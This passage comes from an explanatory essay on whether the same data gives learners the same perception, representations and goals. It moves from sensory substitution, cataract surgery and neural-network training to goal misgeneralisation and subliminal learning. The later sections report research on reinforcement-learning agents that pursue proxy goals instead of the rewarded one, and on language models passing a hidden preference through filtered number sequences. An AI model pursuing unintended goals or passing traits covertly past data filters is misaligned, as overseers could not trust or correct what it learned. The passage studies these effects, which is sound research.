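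The philosophers Ophelia Deroy and Malika Auvray proposed in 2012 that using such a device is more like reading. With practice, readers looking at marks on a page become aware of the story rather than the letters. They haven't gained a new sense, and they can still attend to the letters. A practised user of The vOICe might similarly become aware of a chair across the room while still hearing a sound. This comparison explains why training takes so long and why users can usually still notice the sound or vibration. It explains the ducking less clearly, because users seemed to duck without interpreting anything.

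Activity in visual cortex can't settle the dispute, because it might not feel like sight. In 2003 Susan Hurley and Alva Noë distinguished two possible outcomes when a brain area receives signals from an unusual source. If the area "dominates", its activity feels as it normally would, so any activity in visual cortex would feel like sight. If it "defers", the activity feels like the sense that supplies the signals. The rewired ferrets' behavior suggests deference, since they grouped light that reached auditory cortex with other lights and not with sounds.

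More direct evidence comes from *TMS of the occipital cortex induces tactile sensations in the fingers* (2008), in which researchers applied magnetic pulses to the occipital cortex of blind Braille readers and blindfolded sighted people. The sighted people saw only flashes of light. Some of the blind people felt touches on their fingers, and which finger they felt depended on where the pulse was applied. Activity in visual cortex therefore doesn't have to feel like sight. The blind participants had read Braille for years, so the experiment doesn't show what someone with 70 hours of practice on a sensory substitution device experiences.

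### Why few people use the devices

The chair is more than half a century old, but few blind people use a substitution device every day. Bach-y-Rita acknowledged the delay in practical use, and Peli thinks visual prostheses in general have largely failed to gain acceptance. Cost is not the main obstacle for The vOICe, since the software is free to blind users and the equipment cost about $200 in 2012.

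A larger problem is that the devices take a lot of effort for what they provide. Learning to use one takes dozens of hours, and even trained users need several seconds to identify one letter. A white cane helps people get around without any of this, and a text-to-speech program reads a page far faster. The devices also occupy a sense that blind people rely on. Someone with a display on the tongue can't eat or talk, and someone listening to images converted to sound may miss the sound of a car. Striem-Amit and colleagues suggest bone-conduction earphones, which leave the ears open.

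Sending signals through the eye doesn't guarantee success either. Peli describes 16 people with retinal implants who perceived flashes of light but described the experience as "fundamentally, qualitatively different" from natural vision. This did not change with time, and they eventually stopped using the implants. An implant sends signals from the eye through the optic nerve, as in normal vision, but in a crude and abnormal pattern. Cataract surgery can show how a late learner responds to a much more natural pattern.

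### Molyneux's question

In 1688 William Molyneux, a Dublin lawyer, sent a question to the philosopher John Locke. Suppose a person born blind has learned to tell a cube from a sphere by touch, and then gains sight. Could this person tell which is which by looking? If so, touch and sight must share some notion of shape that does not depend on having seen and felt things together.

Few people could take part in a real test, because surgeons in rich countries usually treat cataracts in infancy. In India, many children go untreated. Pawan Sinha, a neuroscientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded Project Prakash in 2005 to find and treat these children and study how they learn to see. According to *Restoring Vision through “Project Prakash”*, the project had screened over 40,000 children and operated on more than 400.

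Richard Held, Sinha and colleagues published a test of Molyneux's question in 2011 with five patients aged 8 to 17. Before treatment, the patients could tell light from dark but could not see shapes. Within two days of surgery, each child examined a simple solid shape and then tried to pick it out from a pair. They were right 98% of the time when they felt both the sample and the pair, and 92% when they saw both. When they felt the sample but saw the pair, they were right only 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

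Three of the children took the test again with new shapes, one after five days, one after a week and one after nearly five months. They had no special training in between. Discover's *When the Blind Can Suddenly See* reports that they now chose correctly about 80% of the time.

These results suggest that the answer to Molyneux's question is no, though people soon learn to match touch to sight. There are reasons to doubt the negative answer. *Investigating what felt shapes look like* explains that the question concerns shapes that the person sees clearly. *Obstacles to Testing Molyneux's Question Empirically* describes the philosopher John Schwenkler's objection that these children may not have seen the shapes as shapes at all. They could have matched what they saw by a simple feature, such as the number of lines, without any sense of the solid object. If so, they failed to match touch to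 sight because their vision was poor, and the two senses might still share a notion of shape. *Testing geometry and 3D perception in children following vision restoring cataract-removal surgery* also mentions later work in which patients matched touch to sight sooner.

The speed of the improvement suggests that the children's brains were already prepared to connect the senses. Alvaro Pascual-Leone, a neuroscientist, told *ScienceNOW* that the change was too fast for much rewiring and that the children were "not starting from zero". Other links between the senses take longer to form. Most sighted people match the made-up word "bouba" with a rounded shape and "kiki" with a spiky one. *Visual experience shapes the Bouba-Kiki effect and the size-weight illusion* found no sign of this preference in blind people, or in people treated for cataracts during their first few months of sight.

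### Sight that comes late

*Learning to see after early and extended blindness* (May, Arach and colleagues, 2022) points out that even a short period without sight early in life can change how vision develops. For babies born with dense cataracts in both eyes, each week of delay in surgery lowers the acuity they later reach. People treated after years of blindness often have lasting trouble recognizing faces and seeing the overall direction of movement in a scene. Adults who go blind for a while and then regain their sight often recover fully. This difference is hard to explain by the quality of the restored input, and it resembles the lasting effect of closing a kitten's eye early in life.

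Sourav, Kekunnaya and colleagues (2024), in *Sound suppresses earliest visual cortical processing after sight recovery*, found a difference in the first signals that reach the cortex. They tested 14 people born with dense cataracts, who had been blind to patterns for between one month and almost 18 years. All had been able to see for at least three years since surgery. A second group of 15 people had the same operation for cataracts that developed later in childhood, after a period of normal sight. Each patient was matched with a sighted person of the same age and sex.

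Participants saw small striped discs, sometimes with a burst of noise, while scalp electrodes recorded the response that early visual cortex produced within a tenth of a second. This response did not differ substantially between the groups when there was no noise, but with noise it became too weak to detect in the people born with cataracts, while remaining in everyone else. The response seemed to weaken more when the sound came from the same side as the disc.

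All the groups received the same light and sound during the test. Both patient groups had had the same surgery, but one had lacked sight at the start of life and the other later in childhood. Sourav and colleagues suspect that extra connections from the thalamus formed during the early blindness and never fully retracted. They don't show that these connections cause the patients' everyday difficulties, and all the groups responded faster to a light with a sound than to a light alone.

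### Blurred pictures first

Early blindness might also do harm by changing the order in which different kinds of visual input arrive. Newborn babies see a blurred world with little colour, and their eyesight sharpens over the next few years. The retina matures even in a blind child, so a ten-year-old who gains sight skips most of this blurred stage. *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* reports that such children see more sharply than newborns but less sharply than other children, and that their colour sensitivity is normal within days.

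Vogelsang, Gilad-Gutnick and colleagues (2018), in *Potential downside of high initial visual acuity*, propose that missing the blurry vision of early infancy explains why these children have trouble judging the arrangement of features in a face. A small patch of a sharp photograph might show an eyelash or the corner of a mouth. The same patch of a blurred photograph shows almost nothing, so a learner has to combine information from a larger area. To test the idea, the researchers trained artificial neural networks on sharp images, blurred images or one kind followed by the other. Networks that started with blurred images developed larger receptive fields and recognised faces better across a range of sharpness.

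The usual explanation is that these children missed a critical period for learning about faces. The networks show that the new explanation could work, but not that it is true of children. The National Eye Institute's *NIH-funded study proposes blurry vision babies may guide brain development* mentions that children might do better if their sight sharpened gradually after surgery. A trial could help to distinguish between the two explanations. If children whose sight sharpened gradually became better at judging faces than children who saw sharply at once, a missed critical period could not fully explain the children's difficulty with faces.

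The same group made a similar proposal about colour. MIT News' *Study explains why the brain can robustly recognize images, even without color* reports that children treated for cataracts recognised fewer objects in black-and-white pictures than in colour ones, while children with normal sight did equally well with both. The researchers suggested that the treated children relied too much on colour because they had seen it from their first day of sight. Networks trained on greyscale images and then colour ones recognised both. Those trained in the opposite order did worse on greyscale images, even though they had seen them last.

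Wallis and Martin (2025), in *No evidence that late-sighted individuals rely more on color for object recognition*, dispute the finding about children. Many of the sighted children scored close to 100%, which makes equal losses hard to compare. Suppose the loss of colour lowers one child's score from 95% to 90% and another's from 55% to 50%. Both lose five points, but the first child's mistakes double, while the second's increase by only a ninth. Wallis and Martin analysed the same data on a scale that takes this into account. The results were between 3 and 33 times as likely if both groups depended equally on colour as if they didn't. They add that the conclusion depends on which statistical model one considers appropriate. If they are right, the effect that the networks model may not occur in children.

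The effect of training order in networks has held up better, though its size varies. Jinsi, Henderson and Tarr (2023), in *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning*, found that a network learned object categories better if its training images started out blurred. Vogelsang, Vogelsang and Sinha (2025), in *Computationally Probing the Role of Time‐Limited Neuronal Plasticity in Early Visual Development*, compared four training schedules on more than a million photographs of 1,000 kinds of object. Networks saw only sharp images, only blurred images, blurred images for 50 passes through the photographs and then sharp ones for 50, or the reverse.

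The networks trained only on sharp or only on blurred images did poorly on the other kind. Those trained on blurred images and then sharp ones did best overall, while the reverse order gave no such advantage, possibly because a sharp photograph still contains the broad shapes of its blurred version. Later training on sharp images would then reinforce much of what the network had already learned, whereas later training on blurred images would not reinforce what it had learned about fine detail.

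Vogelsang and colleagues also tested in 2025 whether a critical period could protect early learning. They imitated one by reducing the size of the changes to a network in the second half of its training. The blurred-first networks then kept more of their skill with blurred images, but the gain was at most six percentage points. The smaller changes also helped networks on the other schedules a little, so part of the gain did not come from protecting early learning.

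The comparison between the two mixed schedules is cleaner than any comparison between patients. Both kinds of network had the same design and saw the same photographs, blurred and sharp, for the same number of passes. Only the order differed, and the networks ended up with different abilities, so the set of images did not determine the result by itself. Someone who claims that data alone determines what a network learns can count the order as part of the data, but must then specify the whole training history, not just the distribution of examples.

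However, several groups have found that networks recognise objects more reliably when blurred and sharp images alternate throughout training than when the blurred images come first. People get some of this mixture too. *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* points out that things still look blurred to an adult when they are out of focus or far from the centre of gaze.

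## Neural networks: does the same data give the same representations?

Researchers can train the same network twice, which they cannot do with a ferret, and they can give identical data to networks of different designs. They can therefore directly test the claim that data alone determines what a network learns. jbetker, who defends that claim, even says that names like "ChatGPT" and "Claude" refer to datasets rather than to a model's weights. But two networks can produce the same output, as jbetker's image generators did, and still arrange information differently inside. To find out whether they share representations, researchers have to compare the activity of the networks' units.

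### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that neural networks trained with different objectives and on different data are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". For example, a photograph of a dog on a beach and the sentence "a dog runs along the sand" record the same event. If modelling either photographs or sentences well requires a network to capture which things tend to occur together, both kinds of network should come to represent the relations between dogs, beaches and sand in similar ways. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. The training data correspond to the shadows.

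Huh and colleagues expect networks' representations to become more similar as the networks get larger and learn more tasks. Each extra task rules out some representations that worked for the others. Larger networks can also express more solutions, so it is more likely that two of them can both express the best one.

jbetker's claim implies that a different dataset gives a different model. Huh and colleagues instead hypothesize that capable models become more alike even when their datasets differ, because all the datasets describe the same world. Their hypothesis also depends on the learner, since it doesn't predict that small or weak networks will converge.

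### Measuring similarity

Suppose three networks each place four pictures along a line:

| | Cat | Dog | Car | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 12 |
| Network B | 0 | 5 | 11 | 13 |
| Network C | 0 | 5 | 9 | 12 |

Real networks have hundreds or thousands of dimensions instead of one, but the calculation is the same. Huh and colleagues use a measure called mutual nearest neighbours, which depends only on how the pictures rank by closeness. In A and B, the cat and the dog are each other's nearest neighbours, and so are the car and the bus. The nearest neighbours match for all four pictures, so A and B score 1. In C, the dog is 4 units from the car and 5 from the cat, so its nearest neighbour is the car. A and C match on three of the four pictures, so they score 0.75.

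In practice, researchers take several neighbours for each picture and average the share that two networks have in common. With k neighbours and n pictures, two unrelated networks would score k/(n − 1) on average, which is a third in this small example but about 0.01 with ten neighbours and 1,000 pictures.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) instead ranks the distances between all pairs of pictures in each network and correlates the two rankings. A and B score 0.89 rather than 1, partly because the cat and the dog are the closest pair in A, while the car and the bus are the closest in B. Researchers can also use RSA to compare a network with a brain, since it requires only the distances within each.

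Huh and colleagues measured nearest neighbours in 78 vision models and found that the models that could solve more tasks were more alike. They then gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models, and checked whether the same items were neighbours in both. Language models that predicted text better also matched the vision models better. The best match scored only about 0.16, well above chance but far below the maximum of 1.

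These comparisons show a trend but don't isolate its cause, because the 78 models differed in design, objective and data all at once. Huh and colleagues also note that AI architectures are becoming more alike, so strong models may resemble one another partly because their builders make similar choices.

### How much similarity is left after correcting for chance

Some of the apparent convergence comes from how similarity is measured. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that making a network wider or deeper can raise its similarity score with another network even if the two have nothing in common.

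If two unrelated networks are shown the same 1,000 pictures, any feature of one will correlate slightly with any feature of the other by chance, and the squared correlation will average 1/999, or about 0.001. That is negligible for one pair of features. But if each network has 1,000 features, there are a million pairs, and their squared correlations add up to about 1,000. Common similarity measures divide this total by a figure for each network's similarity to itself, but the score is still positive, and it grows with the ratio of features to pictures.

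Depth has a similar effect because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers give 2,304. The highest of 2,304 chance results will usually be higher than the highest of 144.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling one network's pictures, so that its response to a cat might be paired with the other network's response to a bus. They repeat this many times to see what scores arise by chance. If the original analysis reported the highest-scoring pair of layers, they also take the highest-scoring pair after each shuffle. A real score counts only if it exceeds nearly all the shuffled ones.

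After this correction, the trend towards convergence largely disappeared in measures of the overall arrangement of items. Vision and language models still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were. Networks A and B are similar in this way, since every picture has the same neighbour in both although the distances differ. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose the more modest hypothesis that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods.

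Critics have also questioned what the remaining agreement means. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks trained on different kinds of data can align, but rejects the idea that they are uncovering a deeper reality. It points out that Huh and colleagues' mathematical argument assumes that each sensor records every event without losing information. Real sensors do lose information. For example, a photograph of a closed box doesn't show what is inside. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some of the alignment may be spurious correlation, and that a better test would examine how a system uses its representations in a task.

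The test pictures also affect how closely two networks' representations align. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), the models alone probably don't fully explain alignment, because a representation depends on both the network and the data it receives. Two networks might therefore represent holiday photographs similarly but X-rays differently.

There is good evidence that different vision networks learn some of the same representations. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions from networks with different architectures, tasks and training data. The networks shared a core set of dimensions, which also best matched human brain activity. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of its most widely shared dimensions hardly changed its similarity to the brain.

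This could mean that the other dimensions are unimportant, or that the comparison with the brain is insensitive to them. *Representation Biases* explains that networks represent some features much more strongly than others. Language models, for example, represent simple linear features strongly and many complex ones weakly. A similarity score mostly reflects the strong features, so two networks could score as nearly identical and still differ in a weak feature that matters for some task.

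### The same network with different pictures

To test how much data influences what a network learns, researchers can keep the network's design the same and change the training pictures. Huh and colleagues cite work by Conwell and colleagues in which training data had a large effect on how well networks matched the brain. But in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence Between Brains and DINOv3*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2026) point out that most earlier studies used ready-made networks that differed in several ways at once. Raugel and colleagues trained their own networks so that they could change one factor at a time.

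DINOv3 is a vision model that learns from unlabeled images. Raugel and colleagues trained three copies with the same design for the same number of steps, each on ten million images. One copy learned from everyday photographs, one from satellite images and one from microscope images of cells. They then fitted a linear map from each network's activity to the brain activity of people looking at photographs, and tested how well the map predicted brain responses to other photographs.

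Training on any of the three kinds of image made the network more brain-like. Microscope images of cells look very different from pictures of a street, but both contain edges and textures, which may be enough to produce the early stages of a visual system. The copy trained on everyday photographs matched the brain best in every region studied, including V1.

This shows that the choice of training pictures matters, but the test may partly explain why one of the three networks did better. The people in the scanner were looking at everyday scenes, which resemble only that network's training pictures. Raugel and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest recording brain activity while people look at other kinds of image.

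The same study includes a small test of whether the same data is enough to produce similar representations. Four networks with between 21 million and 1.1 billion parameters learned from the same 1.7 billion images. Their average scores rose with size, but only from 0.096 to 0.107. Training made a much larger difference, raising the score of the largest DINOv3 model from 0.03 to 0.09. Among seven other vision models of various designs, scores differed more before training than after. Training on pictures therefore seems to make networks of different designs more alike, at least in how well they predict brain activity. Two networks with the same score could still predict different parts of that activity.

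### Networks that have learned nothing

The score of 0.03 before training is low, but the network had never learned from a picture, so the score must come from its design and the linear map that the researchers fitted afterwards. Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner tested untrained convolutional networks in *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo* (2025). These networks apply the same small filters at every position in an image and then pool the results over neighbouring positions. With enough filters, they predicted activity in the visual cortex of monkeys and humans surprisingly well. Enlarging other kinds of network in a similar way helped much less.

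If an untrained network can match the brain as well as a trained one, its design matters more than its data. Nils Leutenegger, an independent researcher, reported that an untrained network matched V1 better than a trained one, but later found that this result depended on the method of analysis. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (Leutenegger, 2026) describes the original experiment, which used a small convolutional network and brain scans of three people who had looked at 720 pictures of objects. By RSA, the untrained network scored 0.053 in V1 and the trained one 0.022. But each picture's average brightness alone scored 0.054, so matching V1 this well on this test clearly did not require complex visual processing.

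In *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026), Leutenegger repeated the comparison in 28 different ways. The untrained network was clearly ahead in five, the trained one was clearly ahead in nine, and 14 were inconclusive. The trained network was ahead when a fitted linear map was used instead of RSA. It was also ahead in all eight people in a second set of brain scans.

The untrained network's advantage came largely from a response pattern common to all the pictures. High-contrast pictures evoke more of this pattern, so they look similar to one another in the scans whatever they show. The untrained network's score was also raised because its distances depended heavily on its response strength, even more than the trained network's did. When Leutenegger removed the effect of response strength in the second set of scans, the untrained network went from leading by 0.116 to trailing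 by 0.009.

This undermines one comparison between trained and untrained networks, but not the broader point that a network's design gives it some useful structure before training. Leutenegger's networks were also small and matched V1 poorly. Even with the fitted map, simple measures of brightness and contrast matched V1 better than any of the networks did.

### The same pictures with different learning rules

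Leutenegger's original experiment also tested whether the same pictures have the same effect under different learning rules. Networks with the same layout learned from 8,000 small photographs of ten kinds of object, each using one of four rules. Backpropagation, the standard method, calculates how much each connection contributed to the error and changes it accordingly. Feedback alignment sends the error back through fixed random connections instead. Predictive coding adjusts connections to reduce prediction errors within each layer. Spike-timing-dependent plasticity changes each connection according to which of the two simulated neurons it joins fired first.

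| Learning rule | Test pictures named correctly |
|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 75.0% |
| Spike-timing-dependent plasticity | 57.4% |
| Predictive coding | 56.7% |
| Feedback alignment | 38.8% |
| No training | 10.0% |

Networks trained on the same data clearly differed in quality, though these scores come from one run of each method, and longer training might have narrowed the gaps. In the lateral occipital cortex, which responds to the shapes of objects, three of the trained networks matched the brain better than the untrained one did. The trained networks did not differ detectably from each other there, but all the scores were so low that they could have hidden real differences.

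Results from monkeys suggest that the learning rule can affect how closely a network matches early visual areas. In *Cross-Species RSA Reveals Conserved Early Visual Alignment but Divergent Higher-Area Rankings*, Leutenegger (2026) compared the same networks with recordings from single neurons in macaques. In V1, the match was 0.27 for spike-timing-dependent plasticity, 0.18 for no training and 0.16 for backpropagation. These figures come from a single run with corrected software.

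*Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (Leutenegger, 2026) originally reported that predictive coding and spike-timing-dependent plasticity preserved a network's resemblance to V1 better than backpropagation did. This result arose because the software had mistakenly processed the activity of networks trained with those two rules differently from the rest. After the software was fixed, predictive coding reduced the resemblance more than backpropagation did, and Leutenegger withdrew the claim.

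### Random seeds and other starting points

The fixed-learner claim predicts that training the same design again on the same data will give the same result, whatever the initial weights. Two such networks usually look quite different, partly because their units can be in different orders. Swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, rearranges the weights without changing what the network computes. Huh and colleagues cite evidence that networks from different random starts often have very similar weights once researchers put their units in a matching order. In some cases, averaging the weights of separately trained networks even produces a network that works.

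Other differences are real. In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues trained many copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seed. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pictures, but their accuracy varied much more on some kinds of degraded picture. The training data did not fully determine how a network would handle these pictures, so the random seed also affected the result. The seed also strongly affected the disentanglement scores that Locatello and colleagues measured.

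*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, by Akarsh Kumar, Kenneth Stanley and colleagues (2025), describes an extreme case of networks that produce the same output with different internal structure. Each was a small network that drew a single picture by taking a pixel's coordinates and returning its colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures over many generations by choosing the variants they liked. The researchers trained others conventionally to draw the same pictures.

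The bred and conventionally trained networks gave almost the same colour at every pixel but had very different structures. In a bred network that drew a skull, changing one weight could open and close the mouth. Similar changes to the conventionally trained network distorted the skull in messier ways. A complete record of a network's outputs therefore doesn't show how it is organised. But the comparison doesn't show that the same training data can lead to both structures, because people's choices had guided the bred networks through a long series of other pictures.

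Evolution can also shape a network's starting weights, as it shapes a newborn animal's brain. In one simulation of evolution, small networks had to learn facts such as that a canary can fly. Starting from random weights, they learned to separate plants from animals first and birds from fish later. The experimenters then bred networks for their ability to learn. They trained each network briefly and selected those that did best afterwards, but passed on the weights from before the training, so that offspring did not directly inherit anything their parents had learned.

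After 4,000 generations, the newborn networks were no better at the task than networks with random weights. But they learned it in 148 passes through the data instead of about 1,600, and they no longer separated the categories one level at a time. The data and the learning rule were the same as before, so the inherited weights must have changed how fast the networks learned and how their representations developed. These networks were tiny, and the advantage came from breeding them on the same task they later learned.

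### Language models that receive pictures

The closest AI analogue to the ferret surgery is sending a vision network's output into a language model. Huh and colleagues report that Merullo and colleagues did this in 2022, joining the two networks with a single linear map. The combined system could caption pictures and answer questions about them.

A linear map can do little more than rotate, stretch and combine the dimensions of a representation, so for the connection to work, the vision network must already have arranged pictures in a way that the language model could use. This supports the idea that the two kinds of network converge to some extent. A trained language model that receives pictures through a new connection is more like an adult who starts to use a sensory substitution device than like the ferrets, whose auditory cortex developed with visual input from soon after birth.

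In 2021, Kevin Lu and colleagues tried a more drastic change of input. They froze most of the weights of GPT-2, a language model, and trained the rest to classify pictures and perform other tasks unrelated to language. The model did about as well as a similar network trained entirely on those tasks, which suggested that learning from text had produced general-purpose circuits. But Danielle Rothermel and colleagues found that the result depended on a poor choice of learning rate, the setting that controls how much the weights change at each step. With better learning rates, earlier training on text still helped, but only if all the weights were then trained on the new task.

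A network trained first on text can end up better at classifying pictures than one that starts from random weights and trains on the same pictures. The pictures alone therefore do not determine the result, although someone who thinks data alone determines what a network learns could count the earlier text as part of the data.

Language models can also acquire some visual knowledge without pictures. Huh and colleagues describe an experiment by Pratyusha Sharma and colleagues (2024), who asked language models trained only on text to write programs that draw things. The researchers then trained a vision network on the resulting pictures, and it learned reasonably good visual representations without any photographs.

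The language models must have learned something about how things look, such as that a car's wheels are below its body. But their training text came mostly from people who can see and included code for drawing shapes, so much of the visual structure was already in the data in another form. This supports the idea that different kinds of data can carry the same information about the world, but it doesn't show that a learner can do without that information.

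### Colour without sight

Not all information is available through every sense. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour, which they consider an important limit to their hypothesis. People born blind can learn about shapes with their hands but have to learn about colour mainly from what other people say. In this respect they resemble a language model trained only on text.

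In 2021, Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues compared what blind and sighted adults know about colour. Blind people were less likely to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. But both groups thought that two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to have the same colour than two cars were. They also gave similar explanations of why things have the colours they do.

Language seems to have taught the blind participants how colour works more reliably than it taught them the colours of particular things, possibly because people rarely mention that a banana is yellow. A language model may have less trouble with such facts because it learns from far more language than a person could hear in a lifetime, so even rare remarks appear many times. A language model and a blind person who both say that bananas are yellow may therefore have learned it in different ways.

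Kim and colleagues also asked about the colours of invented objects, and the blind participants again made much the same predictions as the sighted ones. The blind participants could not have heard these objects described, so they must have combined what they knew about colour with a more general understanding of why natural and manufactured things look the way they do.

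## Neural networks: does the same data give the same goals?

A delivery robot trained only where the kitchen is the warmest room may be heading for the kitchen or for the warmth, and we can't tell which from its behaviour in training. A real example of this problem comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for touching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained neural networks to play the game by reinforcement learning, which uses reward as the training signal. They put the coin at the right-hand end of every training level.

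An agent that heads for the coin and an agent that just goes right both earn 10 on each of these levels, however many there are. To find out which goal an agent has, experimenters have to put the coin somewhere else and watch where the agent goes.

When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where an agent keeps its skills outside its training conditions but uses them to pursue something other than what the reward was for.

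The number of coins an agent collects can be misleading, because an agent that ignores coins still runs into many of them. In the replication *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain this small difference.

The agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level rather than simply going right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting it pass through the wall, and it kept going right all 114 times it got there. The agent's network also had a critic, a part that estimates how much reward is still to come, and its estimates were highest just before the wall. The critic and the part that chose the moves had learned from the same levels but had picked up different substitutes for the coin.

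### When a few varied levels are enough

Goal misgeneralisation became much rarer when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough to make the agent go for coins wherever they were. Both influence tests show that a small change in the training data can greatly affect what an agent pursues. But in a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese near the top right corner, agents kept using the location as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large area.

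Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues proved in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) that rare exceptions may not be enough to teach an agent the intended goal. Suppose each coin is worth 1 point and lies away from the right-hand end in 1% of levels. An agent that always goes right loses at most 0.01 points per level on average. If training stops once the agent's average score is within 0.01 of the best possible, it may produce this agent. The theorem shows only that this can happen, and the 2% experiment shows that ordinary training can do better.

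Abdel Sadek and colleagues recommend having a second program choose the training levels by looking for those where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. As long as the agent ignores the coin, that program will keep moving the coin away from the end. In their experiments, such methods made goal misgeneralisation less common but did not eliminate it.

### What breaks the tie

When two goals fit the training levels equally well, the learner's inductive bias determines which one it learns. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour counted for more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite tendency in a larger experiment. The mazes and objects looked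 different in the two experiments, so comparing them doesn't show why the preferences differed.

Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes. Some learned to reach a single object, such as a red cross, and others to reach one object and then another. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. Training had not required consistent choices between the objects in these pairs, but the agents' choices were fairly consistent.

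To measure this, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent. The probability that the agent chooses A over B is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's. If A scores 2, B scores 1 and C scores 0, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73%, and A over C 88%. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

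Preferences from the first stage of training often persisted after the second, even for features that no longer earned a reward. The order of the stages could matter a lot when the two target objects shared a feature. Across all the agents, however, a model that left out the order predicted preferences almost as well as one that included it.

Reward can also widen a lead that one goal has from the start. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse a simple learner that picks at random from a fixed set of policies, or ways of behaving. Training changes only the probability of each policy, by raising or lowering a score. For policy i, the score changes at the rate

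wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

where wᵢ is the policy's current probability, rᵢ is its average reward, and r̄ is the average reward over all the policies. Suppose "go right" starts with a probability of 0.3 and "reach the coin" with 0.1, and both earn 1. The remaining policies earn nothing, so r̄ is 0.4. The score for "go right" then rises at a rate of 0.18, and the score for "reach the coin" at only 0.06. "Go right" pulls further ahead although it earns no more. A Bayesian learner would have left the odds at 3 to 1.

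Barzdukas and colleagues then built a language model that behaves roughly like this mixture. They trained it on two invented characters' answers to multiple-choice questions. Alice answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, and Bob does the reverse. When they then rewarded the model for correct answers to questions labelled A, its accuracy on these rose from 40% to 63%. On identical questions labelled B, its accuracy fell from 40% to zero, because the model now almost always answered as Alice. The set-up is artificial, but it shows how strongly the effect of a reward can depend on what a model has already learned.

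### Preferences hidden in numbers

Researchers have also run sufficiency tests on language models. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers. They then fine-tuned (trained a little further) a second copy of the model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal, even though it was fine-tuned only on numbers.

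Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning. It largely failed when the student had started from a different model. They explained the difference with a theorem about learners that share their initial weights. In a simplified version, the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small change δ, and g describes how one of the model's outputs responds to each weight. The gap between the teacher's output and the student's is then g·δ. Training moves the student's weights by a small step in proportion to (g·δ)g, and the overlap between that step and δ is proportional to

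(g·δ)(g·δ) = (g·δ)²

A square can't be negative, so imitating the teacher never moves the student's weights away from the teacher's, whatever the output is about. If δ came from a small amount of training to love owls, a step that overlaps with δ makes the student favour owls too. The guarantee doesn't apply to a student with different initial weights, because its g is different.

In the owl experiment, however, the teacher and the student began with identical weights and differed only in the instruction. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that such an instruction shifts the teacher's internal activity in a fairly constant direction, and that training on the numbers produces a similar shift in the student. The student acquired almost none of the preference when they removed this direction from the teacher but kept the instruction,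 and it acquired the preference when they added the direction without the instruction.

The same shift in a model affects both which animals it favours and which numbers it writes, but the link between the two is partly specific to each model. In one comparison, shifting one model towards a trait made it worse at predicting the numbers that another model wrote when shifted towards the same trait. Training on those numbers should therefore do little to move a student built on a different model towards the trait.

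The effect does cross between models, but it is usually much weaker. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used versions of the small model Pythia-160M that differed in initial weights, the order of their training text, or both. They also trained control students on numbers from a teacher with no special preference. The table shows how many students were more likely than every control to name the animal, and the typical gain among those students.

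| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initial weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

In this family, shared initial weights clearly helped pass on the preference. In a second family, OLMo, models with the same training text but different initial weights passed on slightly more of it than models with the same initial weights but different text. Tang and colleagues also let students learn from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. Students built from the same model as the teacher then had no consistent advantage, perhaps because those probabilities cover animal names and so show the preference more directly.

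### The same model and the same numbers

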